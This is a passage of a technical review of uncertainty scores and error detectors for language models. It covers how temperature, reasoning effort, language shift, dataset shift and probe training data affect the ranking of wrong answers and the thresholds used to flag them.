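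This is the best reason to expect that disagreement can still work when nobody can change the temperature, but it doesn't guarantee a good ranking. If a model's reasoning varies but always ends in the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero. On a hard question, a model may reach the right answer in only 70% of its runs, which gives a higher entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues saw something similar in base models on school arithmetic.

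Reasoning effort has partly replaced temperature as the setting that users can change. It controls how long the model thinks and could well change how often repeated answers agree, so a cut-off chosen at one level may be wrong at another. Upgrading a model can change the level by accident. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives medium as the default, whereas Opus 5 used high. Even at the same level, the newer model tends to think more than Opus 5.

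An operator could save money by generating the answer at high effort and the extra samples at low effort. This resembles using separate temperatures for the answer and the samples, except that the model does less reasoning for the samples. The samples may therefore disagree on questions that the model gets right with more reasoning. The operator should test the method on labelled questions before relying on it.

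Anthropic notes that thinking also counts towards the maximum output length on Claude Fable 5.2, so a low limit can end a response before any answer appears. Those responses should count as missing samples. Grouping them as one "meaning" would make the model look more uncertain, or completely certain if none of the sampled responses contained an answer.

### What a second set of samples costs

Reasoning makes repeated sampling more expensive because Anthropic charges for thinking tokens as output, even when it does not show them to the user. On 28 November 2026, Anthropic listed Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The table gives the cost at these prices for a 1,000-token prompt and for a question about a 50,000-token document, assuming that each response has 580 tokens of reasoning and a 20-token answer.

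| Prompt and method | First answer | Ten more answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, standard price | $0.016 | $0.16 |
| Short prompt, extra answers in a batch | $0.016 | $0.08 |
| Long prompt, no caching | $0.212 | $2.12 |
| Long prompt, with caching | $0.262 | $0.22 |

Ten extra answers to each of 100,000 short questions would add $16,000 to a $1,600 bill. Batch processing halves the extra cost, but the provider decides when to process each batch, so batching suits an overnight audit better than a live service.

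Caching makes repeated sampling cheaper for systems that answer questions about long documents than the usual count of eleven units for ten samples suggests. The operator pays $5 per million tokens to store the prompt for five minutes and $0.20 per million each time another request reuses it. Ten extra answers then cost less than the first one. Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for ordinary input and output, but the same for reading from the cache.

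### When the application needs greedy answers

A company may fix the temperature itself because it wants the same question to get the same answer every time, for example so that an auditor can repeat a decision. If the provider lets users choose the temperature, the company can still run a second pass at a higher temperature to compute the uncertainty score, as Seifi and colleagues did.

If there is no time or money for a second pass, uncertainty can only be estimated from the scores of the single answer. Repeating the greedy request would not help, because the answers would differ only where two tokens are nearly tied and rounding errors change which one is chosen. Question A has no near-tie, so the repeats would all match and the model would look perfectly certain.

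Anthropic notes that a temperature of zero did not guarantee identical outputs even on earlier models that accepted the setting. On newer models, which do not accept it, a company that needs to repeat an answer exactly has to store it and look it up. The stored answer is still a single random draw, so its uncertainty score should come from fresh samples.

### When log-probabilities are missing or incomplete

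Moslonka and colleagues designed their 2025 detector for APIs that return the log-probabilities of only a few top tokens. It needs only one normally sampled answer. The detector computes −p log p for every reported token at each position, adds these values within each position, and averages the sums across the answer. The result, called the entropy production rate, is an estimate of average token entropy.

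A second version learns from labelled answers how to use the entropy contributions of the first-ranked token, the second-ranked token and so on. It can therefore distinguish positions that have almost the same entropy for different reasons. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats, and each token contributes half. If one token has a probability of 85% and five others have 3% each, the entropy is 0.66 nats, but the top token contributes only 0.14. The learned version can treat one of these patterns as a sign of a wrong answer and the other as harmless. Because the labels show which pattern goes with wrong answers, this version could also correct some of the errors that a badly chosen temperature causes in the ranking of questions like A and B.

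Moslonka and colleagues report that the learned version detected wrong answers significantly better than the plain rate on several question-answering datasets and models, using fewer than ten log-probabilities per token. The learned version needs labelled answers, so tuning shift can affect it as it affects a fitted temperature.

The detector needs some log-probabilities from the provider, but OpenAI now excludes them whenever a GPT-6 model reasons. An operator could use the detector on GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off, but its scores would then describe the answer Luna gives without reasoning. Using them to judge an answer from GPT-6 Astra, or from Luna with reasoning on, would assume that this answer and Luna's answer without reasoning are wrong on the same questions. Reasoning presumably corrects many of the errors in quick answers, so the scores would raise false alarms on those questions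 and could miss mistakes that arise during reasoning.

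## Shift experiments: error ranking and decision thresholds on new data

Unlike the temperature, the questions users ask can't be held constant. New questions can make an uncertainty score worse at ranking wrong answers above right ones. Even if the ranking holds, a threshold chosen on earlier questions can flag far too few or far too many answers. AUROC and PRR reveal only the loss of ranking, because neither depends on a threshold.

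### Questions in a less familiar language

Detecting unfamiliar questions and detecting wrong answers are different tasks, since a model may answer an unfamiliar question correctly. Malinin and Gales, who defined PRR, tested uncertainty scores on both tasks in machine translation and speech recognition. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) studied error detection in languages that probably make up little of a model's training data. This is a form of model shift.

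Four instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models answered factual questions about capitals, countries and official languages, with about 2,400 to 2,500 questions on each topic. The questions tested the same facts in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but GPT-4o-mini translated them, and a hand check found mistakes in about one translation in ten. The models also took multiple-choice exams in every language except Urdu.

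In every language, Datta and colleagues graded the greedy answer and computed semantic entropy from 20 samples at temperature 1.0. A change of decoding settings therefore can't explain the differences between languages. Each cell gives the average accuracy of the four models, followed by the average AUROC of semantic entropy:

| Questions | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
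| Capitals | 77% / 0.71 | 64% / 0.64 | 32% / 0.59 | 28% / 0.61 | 26% / 0.59 |
| Countries | 78% / 0.77 | 51% / 0.68 | 34% / 0.70 | 28% / 0.70 | 27% / 0.70 |
| Official languages | 81% / 0.68 | 74% / 0.66 | 41% / 0.69 | 31% / 0.66 | 38% / 0.69 |
| Science and engineering exams | 61% / 0.62 | 54% / 0.63 | 42% / 0.57 | 42% / 0.56 | not tested |
| Humanities exams | 66% / 0.61 | 56% / 0.62 | 46% / 0.57 | 42% / 0.56 | not tested |

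Datta and colleagues conclude that error detection degrades much less than accuracy under distribution shift. Their main measure divides the change in accuracy by the change in AUROC. This favors the detectors because a useless detector still has an AUROC of 0.5, while accuracy on open-ended questions can fall almost to zero.

Accuracy and AUROC often show similar losses when measured from those floors. On capitals, accuracy fell by two thirds between English and Urdu, and semantic entropy's AUROC margin over chance fell by more than half, from 0.21 to 0.09. On the science exams in Bengali, where guessing would get 25% right, accuracy and AUROC both lost about half their margin over chance. The conclusion holds better for official languages, where AUROC hardly changed.

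A steady AUROC doesn't show that the score still finds the same errors. AUROC can rise because a model makes extra errors that are easy to detect, as probably happened in Cacioli's temperature sweep. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 87% of the questions about official languages correctly in English and 53% in Urdu, yet the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.64 in English to 0.75 in Urdu.

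Grading errors have the opposite effect. The automatic grader checked whether the model's answer contained the reference answer, so it rejected correct names that were spelled differently. When people checked the 70-billion-parameter model's answers about capitals by hand, they agreed with the grader on 90% of the English answers but only 80–82% of the answers in each other language. If a fifth of all Urdu answers were right but marked wrong, a true AUROC of about 0.62 would be measured as 0.59. Spelling differences may therefore explain part of the measured loss on capitals.

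The same study tested a version of SelfCheckGPT based on word overlap, but those results look unreliable. For the smaller Mistral model on English capitals, the AUROC was 0.71 with 20 samples, but the average over runs with 10, 15 and 20 samples was only 0.58. The other two runs must have averaged close to chance (0.5), and going from 15 to 20 samples is unlikely to make that much difference.

Token entropy shows how a cut-off could go wrong across languages. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on capitals:

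| | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 32% | 28% | 28% |
| Average entropy of the first answer token | 0.45 | 0.46 | 1.66 | 0.61 |

The model is about equally bad in Hindi and Bengali, but its first token is no more uncertain in Hindi than in English. An uncertainty cut-off chosen on English questions would probably flag many Bengali answers and miss most of the Hindi errors. One possible reason is that the tokeniser splits words in these languages into more pieces, so the first token may determine only a fragment of the answer.

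Datta and colleagues sampled only at temperature 1.0, so their results can't show whether that temperature suits Urdu as well as English. The models' probabilities were usually more spread out in the three South Asian languages, so sampling at a lower temperature might have ranked the errors better there. A temperature sweep within each language would test this.

### Moving a threshold to other questions

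To test thresholds under tuning shift, Bakman and colleagues compared 19 scores on Llama-3-8B and 16 of them on GPT-4o-mini, since the other three require access to a model's internal state. In each run, they chose the thresholds using 500 labelled questions and tested them on 1,000 questions from the same dataset or another. For scores that need several samples, they used five.

Their measure, average recall error, starts from a target such as "flag 80% of the wrong answers". They find the threshold that achieves the target on the 500 labelled calibration questions, then record the recall, which is the share of wrong answers in the test set that this threshold flags. The measure is the average absolute difference between target and recall over 1,001 targets from 0% to 100%.

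Suppose the calibration questions produce four wrong answers, with uncertainty scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The test questions also produce four, with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The system flags every answer that scores at or above the threshold:

| Target | Threshold | Recall on the test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 | 0% | 25 points |
| 50% | 0.6 | 25% | 25 points |
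| 75% | 0.4 | 50% | 25 points |
| 100% | 0.2 | 75% | 25 points |

With these four targets, the average recall error is 0.25, yet the ranking can be perfect. If all the right answers in the test set score below 0.1, the AUROC is 1. The scores have moved down by 0.1, which keeps their order the same but makes every threshold too high.

Over the full range of targets, the error is at most 0.5, which occurs when a system flags everything or nothing regardless of the target. These are the errors on TriviaQA with thresholds from three datasets, including GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

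| Score | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: Natural Questions | Llama: GSM8K | GPT: TriviaQA | GPT: Natural Questions | GPT: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Sequence probability, length-normalised | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Eccentricity (similarity) | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Degree matrix (similarity) | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.142 |
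| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |

On Llama, moving the calibration from TriviaQA to GSM8K doubled the error for semantic entropy. The error for P(True) rose sevenfold to 0.255, halfway to the worst possible value. With an error that large, an operator who wanted to catch 80% of the wrong answers might catch only 55%, or might catch nearly all of them but also flag many right ones. The measure takes absolute values, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

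Eccentricity was far more stable than the degree matrix score, although both use the same kind of pairwise comparisons between samples. The degree matrix score is essentially one minus the average similarity, so it shifts whenever answers to one type of question resemble each other more than answers to another type. Eccentricity uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities. These have a fixed length whatever the general level of similarity, which may explain the stability.

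Only four scores stayed below 0.10 in every test on both models, including tests on GSM8K with thresholds from TriviaQA. They were semantic entropy, two versions of eccentricity, and MARS, which gives more weight to the probabilities of tokens that matter most to the answer.

A low average recall error isn't enough to recommend a score, though. Random numbers between 0 and 1 would do very well on this measure, since any threshold flags about the same share of them on every dataset. The measure also ignores correct answers that a threshold wrongly flags. Operators need to read it alongside AUROC or PRR.

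Stated confidence did badly on Llama even when both sets of questions came from TriviaQA. Models tend to state only a few round numbers, so most targets probably have no matching threshold. Count-based scores from five samples have the same limitation.

### Why GPT-4o-mini looks less regular

With GPT-4o-mini, thresholds from Natural Questions gave a lower error on TriviaQA than thresholds from TriviaQA for 10 of the 16 scores. Chance is a simpler explanation than Natural Questions being the better guide, because recall depends only on the wrong answers and a good model produces few of them.

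If the calibration questions contain 150 wrong answers and the test questions contain 300, all from the same source, random variation alone produces an average recall error of about 0.03. This is close to most of Llama's results when the datasets match. With 50 and 100 wrong answers, which is plausible for a stronger model on TriviaQA, the error from chance is about 0.05. If Natural Questions, which is harder, supplied 250 wrong answers for choosing the threshold instead of 50, that error would fall to about 0.04. The reduction could outweigh the error added by a small real shift.

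The tests on GSM8K support this reading. For GPT-4o-mini, all 16 scores had a higher error with thresholds from TriviaQA than with thresholds from GSM8K. The error rose from 0.026 to 0.063 for semantic entropy and from 0.056 to 0.179 for P(True).

### Typing errors and earlier conversation

Bakman and colleagues found that most scores kept their PRR when they added typing errors or chat history to the prompt. This held even when they altered two characters instead of one, or took the history from a different dataset, such as arithmetic questions before a trivia question.

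A score based on the model's attention was the main exception for chat history. History from the same dataset sometimes helped. On GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, for example, it raised the PRR of probability-based scores, perhaps because the earlier questions served as worked examples.

These tests measured only ranking. If a long conversation makes all of a model's answers more uniform, PRR could stay the same while a fixed threshold flags fewer of them. An operator whose users hold long conversations therefore has reason to set the threshold using questions that follow a realistic conversation history.

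### How a good ranking and a fixed threshold come apart

A threshold can fail even when the scores of right and wrong answers stay the same. Suppose a system flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones in both English and Urdu, a better result than semantic entropy produced in any language in Datta's study. Suppose also that accuracy is 77% in English and 26% in Urdu, the averages for capitals.

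In English, the system delivers 62 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, so 7% of delivered answers are wrong. In Urdu, it delivers 21 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 42% are wrong. An operator who has promised users a fixed error rate needs a stricter threshold in Urdu, but can't know how strict without some estimate of its accuracy on Urdu questions.

Changing the temperature could cause a similar failure even if the questions stay the same. If P(True) is calculated with "True" and "False" rescaled to add up to one, an answer with a P(True) of 0.8 has an uncertainty of 0.20. Lowering the scoring temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces that uncertainty to 0.06. A cut-off of 0.10 therefore flags the answer before the change but not after it, although the ranking of the answers stays the same.

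The ranking can also change when answers are sampled. If a system flags every question on which five samples disagree, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the flag rate from 83% to 17% for questions like B from the theory section, but only from 91% to 84% for questions like A. The operator would see fewer flags overall and might think the model had improved.

The size of this effect on real questions is inferred, because Bakman and colleagues moved thresholds between datasets, not between temperatures. To measure it directly, one could choose a threshold at temperature 1, apply it to the same kind of question at 0.7, and then repeat the test with a new kind of question to see whether the effects of the two changes add up or partly cancel.

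### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee. For a multiple-choice question, it returns a set of options instead of one. Coverage is the probability that this set contains the correct option. A system could answer directly when the set has one member and pass the question to staff otherwise.

Suppose an operator wants 90% coverage and has 19 labelled calibration questions:

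1. For each question, compute one minus the model's probability for the correct option. A high value means that the model gave the correct option little chance.
2. Sort the 19 values and take the 18th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, keep every option for which one minus the probability is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, this keeps all options with a probability of at least 15%.

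The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new question could swap places with any calibration question without changing the probability of any outcome. The new question's value is then equally likely to have any of the 20 possible ranks, and 18 of those ranks put it at or below the threshold, which gives 90% coverage. Ties can only raise the coverage. If the new questions come from a harder subject, their values tend to be higher and coverage falls below 90%.

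Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to fix this by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Their method needs a batch of new questions but not their answers. It embeds all the questions and trains a classifier to tell the calibration questions from the new ones. Each calibration question's weight is the classifier's estimate of the odds that it is a new one, adjusted for the sizes of the two groups.

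The method then adds an artificial value of infinity, with as much weight as the heaviest calibration question, and sets the threshold at the point below which 90% of the total weight lies. This value makes the threshold more cautious when only a few calibration questions are relevant.

In the example, suppose the four highest of the 19 values belong to questions that resemble the new subject. They get a weight of 2 each, and the other 15 get 0.75. The threshold moves from the second-highest value to the highest, so the sets grow. With weights of 3 and 0.5, even the highest value isn't enough to reach 90%, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains all the options.

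Lin and colleagues tested the method on 17 exam subjects from MMLU, calibrating on one and testing on another. This gave 272 ordered pairs for each of 16 open models, with six options per question and a target coverage of 90%. Coverage under standard conformal prediction fell well below the target on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several. Weighting raised the median coverage of every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but it also made the prediction sets modestly larger.

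Lin and colleagues prove that weighting guarantees coverage of at least 90% minus a penalty, rather than the full 90%. The penalty depends on how much the distribution of values for the new questions differs from that for the heavily weighted old ones. Computing it requires labels for the new questions. The penalty is small if similar questions produce similar values in both subjects. It can be large if, for example, the model is well calibrated on the old subject but overconfident on the new one, because weights based on the text of the questions can't correct that.

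The weights can't correct a change of temperature, either. If an operator calibrates at one scoring temperature and then uses another, the old and new values are no longer exchangeable, even when the questions come from the same source. The classifier would find no difference between the questions, so the weights would all be about equal and the method would keep a threshold that no longer fits. If the operator has stored the full probabilities of the options, they can fix this by recomputing the calibration values at the new temperature, which requires no new labels.

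These experiments used option probabilities rather than sampled text, so they provide little evidence about thresholds for semantic entropy. Lin and colleagues leave to later work both open-ended answers and shifts over time that make a model's knowledge outdated.

### Calibrating on agreement instead of labels

An operator who can calibrate on the new questions without labels doesn't need to weight the old ones. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) proposes BASC, which calibrates without labels by checking whether two answers agree.

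For each unlabelled question, the model generates two answers. BASC computes a confidence score from the first answer alone, such as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. It then uses isotonic regression to fit a step function that never decreases, which maps this score to how often the two answers agree. If 100 first answers score close to 0.9 and the second answer agrees with 72 of them, an answer with that score gets a confidence of about 72%. After the fitting, the system needs only one answer per question.

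A single comparison provides almost no information about one question, but the average over many questions with similar scores is informative. Zollo and colleagues can therefore calibrate with 800 answers to 400 questions, whereas estimating agreement separately for each question would take many samples.

They tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics and, for six of them, factual questions. One version of BASC adjusts the model's token probabilities. Another first learns a score from the model's internal activations, using agreement in place of labels. The table gives average calibration errors when the calibration questions come from the same dataset as the test questions and when they come from another dataset of the same kind:

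| Method | Mathematics, same dataset | Mathematics, other dataset | Factual, same dataset | Factual, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, unadjusted | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| BASC with token probability | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| BASC with learned score | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 new samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

Adjusting token probabilities more than halved the error on the same dataset but made them worse on another mathematics dataset, probably because a token probability of 0.9 corresponds to different rates of agreement on the two datasets. The learned score transferred better, but on mathematics its advantage over no adjustment was small (0.095 against 0.101).

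Changing the language did less damage. Zollo and colleagues calibrated on one group of languages and tested on another, within a single mathematics dataset. BASC lowered the error of token probabilities from 0.135 to 0.081, and the learned score had an error of 0.076.

BASC improves ranking much less than it improves calibration. With matching datasets, the average AUROC was 0.66 for token probabilities, 0.65 after adjustment and 0.69 for the learned score from two answers per question. Measuring agreement with 100 new samples gave 0.84, so an operator who mainly wants to find wrong answers still has good reason to sample repeatedly.

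The method's theoretical guarantee covers only agreement, and it holds only if the new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/6) × √(log n), where n is the number of calibration questions. For 400 questions, the bound is 0.90 times an unspecified constant, while the worst possible error is 1. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight at such sizes, so the case for BASC depends on the experiments.

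They also varied the temperature of the second answer. On two models, values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gave similar calibration and AUROC, with slightly better results at higher temperatures. Each test used the temperature at which BASC had been calibrated, so the results show that BASC works at several settings, but not whether a step function fitted at 0.5 would still be right at 0.9.

An operator may not need the function to stay accurate when the questions or decoding settings change, because they can generate two answers to each of a few hundred new questions and fit it again. This also works with a model that returns only text. One version uses a separate open model to turn the question and answer into an embedding, and its calibration error and AUROC were almost the same as those of the version that reads internal activations.

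Refitting makes the confidence match the new rate of agreement, which may be far from the new accuracy. On factual questions, even agreement with 100 samples had a calibration error of 0.14, about four times the error on mathematics. Like semantic entropy, BASC can't detect a misconception that the model repeats in every answer. Detecting it would require labelled answers.

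## Shift experiments: trained detectors that need no sampling

A probe computes its score from the model's internal activations on a single answer, so scoring requires no choice of sampling temperature and adds little computation. But a probe has to be trained, and one trained on one kind of question may rank errors badly on another. In a test of more than 2,000 probes, nearly every design trained on other datasets did worse on short answers than the sequence probability score, which needs no training.

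### Training a probe

The usual procedure is:

1. Let the model answer a set of questions, often by greedy decoding, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. For each answer, store a hidden state, which is the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 numbers.
3. Fit a small classifier that predicts the mark from the hidden state.

SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses a four-layer network as the classifier, with about 1.1 million weights on Llama-3.1-8B. If the network is trained on only 1,800 examples, many different settings of the weights will fit them equally well, and nothing in training favours one that also works on other questions.

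Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, replaced the right-or-wrong marks with semantic entropy, which can be computed without reference answers. For each question, they stored a hidden state from the greedy answer, sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed count-based semantic entropy. They labelled each value high or low, using the cut-off that made the values within each group as similar as possible, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state.

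The probe does need a temperature, but only during training. For questions A and B from the theory section, a cut-off between their entropies would label B high at temperature 1 but A high at 0.5. An operator who downloads a finished probe can't change that temperature without sampling new answers and retraining. Kossen and colleagues trained only at temperature 1, so we can't tell from their work how much the choice matters.

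On familiar data, their probes detected errors about as well as probes trained on correctness. On unfamiliar datasets, their probes did better, by 0.08 to 0.11 AUROC for four models giving short answers and by 0.02 and 0.06 for two models giving long ones. They still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

One explanation is that correctness probes learn cues that work only on their training data. Semantic entropy probes can do this too. BioASQ contains many yes-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings, and a probe can predict low entropy there just by recognising the question type. But a check on TriviaQA suggests that the semantic entropy probes learned more than such cues. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer, the model's semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions also fell, although no training question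 had come with a passage.

The paper describes its transfer test in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the others, but according to a figure caption, they were trained on every dataset except the one used for testing. Later experiments show that this difference matters a good deal.

### ProbeDrift

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbeDrift, a test suite that keeps six test sets fixed and changes the source of the probes' 1,800 training examples. Three of the test sets, TriviaQA, CoQA and SciQ (science questions), have answers of about two words. The other three, PubMedQA (biomedical questions) and two sets of news articles to summarise, have answers of about 38 words on average. The researchers graded answers with AlignScore, a model that rates how well an answer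 agrees with the reference.

These are the average PRRs for Llama-3.1-8B. The two tasks are question answering and summarisation, and both probes use the SAPLMA design:

| Training data | Middle-layer probe, short | Final-layer probe, short | Sequence probability, short | Middle-layer probe, long | Sequence probability, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
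| Nine other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beat sequence probability only when its training and test data came from the same dataset. Of the eleven methods in the study, only one beat sequence probability on Llama after any change of training data. Its lead was 0.02, and its score includes sequence probability. None did so on Gemma-2-9B. On long answers, most probes fell to about chance.

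The five levels don't get steadily harder. For question answering, the level that trains on a single dataset from the same task always uses MedQUAD, which contains medical questions. Its answers are probably much longer than the two words typical of SciQ. A middle-layer probe trained on MedQUAD had a PRR of 0.46 on TriviaQA and 0.03 on CoQA. Training on three summarisation datasets worked better on average, perhaps because they are more varied.

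The table shows one training run per probe, so some of the differences are also noise. Stacey and colleagues repeated some runs with five random seeds on a smaller suite of three test sets (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA). For the middle-layer probe trained on summaries, the five runs averaged 0.22, while the published run had 0.30. The fall from 0.63 is far too large to be chance, but the order of the last three rows could be.

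Sequence probability stays at 0.57 in all five rows because only the probes' training data change. It has no training data, and the questions, answers and token probabilities are the same in every row, so its column repeats one measurement. The constant value is therefore not evidence that sequence probability copes well with unfamiliar inputs. A comparison between test sets is more relevant, and there its PRR ranged from 0.69 on TriviaQA to −0.13 on one of the summarisation sets.

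### Layers, tokens and graders

Choices that hardly matter on familiar data can matter a lot elsewhere. The next table averages six models on the smaller suite:

| Hidden state | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over answer tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Final layer, average over answer tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last answer token | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

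The final layer prepares the model's next token, so its hidden states probably contain more about wording and less about whether the answer is right. The last token may have a similar problem, since its hidden state could reflect how answers in one dataset tend to end. On Llama and Gemma, detectors using a random token from the answer did worse than those using the last token on familiar data (0.42 against 0.57), but better after training on the other task (0.20 against 0.09).

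Changing the classifier made less difference, except that some ways of fitting linear probes transferred badly. Training on four times as much data raised the middle-layer probe's PRR on Llama only from 0.36 to 0.40 when the data came from the nine other datasets, and from 0.30 to 0.32 when it came from the other task.

The grader had a much larger effect on long answers. When Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade both the training and the test answers on PubMedQA, the probe had a PRR of 0.69 on familiar data, 0.31 after training on the nine other datasets and 0.46 after training on summaries. When they graded the test answers with AlignScore instead, the same probes had PRRs of −0.08, −0.11 and 0.13. The two graders evidently give low grades to different answers. For example, AlignScore gave low grades to answers that said only yes or no, even though such answers may be correct.

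The near-chance results therefore don't prove that hidden states contain nothing useful about long answers. Methods other than probes also did poorly on the same answers. With AlignScore as the grader, semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.04 and the best similarity scores had 0.10. A small human check favoured GPT-5 over AlignScore as the grader on one summarisation set, but it used 50 pairs of answers and one judge, who was an author of the paper, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

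### Why a good probe fails elsewhere

A probe can fail on new data because the hidden states contain no sign of errors, or because the sign has a different form. The second explanation has better support. The clearest evidence comes from *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which reports that probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they did worse than chance, at 0.18 to 0.47, yet a probe refitted on HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions that separated right from wrong answers in the two datasets were almost at right angles. Training on several datasets together improved transfer.

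Other studies found smaller losses. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, trained a probe on the pattern of attention between tokens. Training the probe on CoQA instead of the dataset being tested lowered its AUROC from 0.889 to 0.786 on TriviaQA and from 0.829 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports good transfer in both directions between GSM8K and OlympiadBench. Both are sets of mathematics problems, so this is a near shift, even though OlympiadBench is much harder.

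How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama probe kept 81% of its advantage over a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome when it moved between datasets. The Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than the baseline after the move. This comparison uses accuracy at a fixed cut-off, so a bad cut-off could explain some of the failure even if the probes' rankings carried over.

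### Falling back on sequence probability

Stacey and colleagues propose Hybrid Back-Off, which trusts the probe less as an answer moves away from the training data. It first computes the Mahalanobis distance between the answer's hidden state and the training examples, a distance that allows for how the training data spread out in each direction. R is the rank of this distance among the training distances, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The method then ranks the answers by each score and combines the ranks:

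- If R is 0.5 or less, sequence probability gets a weight of R + 0.5 and the probe gets the rest.
- If R is above 0.5, sequence probability gets all the weight.

An answer with R = 0.2 therefore gets 70% of its score from sequence probability. Even on familiar data, about half of the answers should have R above 0.5, which gives the probe an average weight of only about one eighth. That was still enough to raise the PRR on Llama's short answers from 0.57 to 0.66.

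When trained on the nine other datasets, the combined score had a PRR of 0.61 on both models, which beat sequence probability alone on Llama (0.57) but not on Gemma (0.64). At the three remaining levels, the combined score matched sequence probability to two decimal places, so it was robust there because it no longer used the probe. On long answers, falling back on a score that does no better than chance lowered PRR. On familiar data, Llama's PRR was 0.20 for the combination and 0.32 for the probe alone.

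The fallback also brings back some dependence on temperature, because the scoring temperature can change how sequence probability ranks answers. Ranks are also difficult to use in a live service, which receives questions one at a time and would have to rank each new answer against stored ones.

### The feature-gap method

A 2025 method needs far less fitting and reportedly transfers better than SAPLMA. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, designed it for questions about a supplied passage. (Bakman also led the threshold experiments in the previous section.)

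The theory compares the model with an ideal version of itself that has the best possible prompt. The cross-entropy between the ideal and actual next-token distributions has two parts. One is the entropy of the ideal distribution, which reflects real ambiguity. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual distribution is from the ideal one and satisfies

divergence ≤ 2‖W‖ × ‖h* − h‖.

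Here h and h* are the final hidden states of the actual and ideal models, and W is the matrix that turns hidden states into logits. W is fixed, so the bound depends only on the gap between the hidden states.

Nobody can observe h*, so Bakman and colleagues guess that three features account for most of the gap: reliance on the passage, comprehension of it, and honesty. To find the honesty direction, they run the model on the same answer twice, once with a prompt to be honest and once with a prompt to lie, and subtract the hidden states. They repeat this over 256 labelled examples and take the main direction of the differences. For the other two features, they use different pairs of prompts. They then use the labels to choose a layer for each feature and three weights for combining the features.

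The derivation gives the score limited support, because two questions can have the same upper bound but very different divergences, and the choice of three features is a hypothesis. In practice the method is a linear probe with three inputs, so there is good reason to expect it to overfit less than SAPLMA, which has about a million weights.

Bakman and colleagues' method had a higher PRR than SAPLMA on familiar data in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. With Llama on HotpotQA, for example, its PRR was 0.67 and SAPLMA's was 0.53. Their method also generalized better when each method was trained on one of the three datasets and tested on another.

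These results don't contradict ProbeDrift. All three datasets in the feature-gap study consist of questions about a supplied passage, so the task and format stay nearly the same. In ProbeDrift, a detector can be trained on news summaries and tested on questions with two-word factual answers. The feature-gap transfer test also compares only the two trained methods. Stacey and colleagues found that SAPLMA usually lost to an untrained score after a shift, so the feature-gap method could beat SAPLMA and still lose to that score.

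The studies also trained SAPLMA on different amounts of data, 256 examples in one and 1,800 in the other, which may have exaggerated the advantage of a method with three weights. Running both methods on ProbeDrift's splits would settle much of this, but two of the three features need a passage, so the comparison would have to exclude questions without one.

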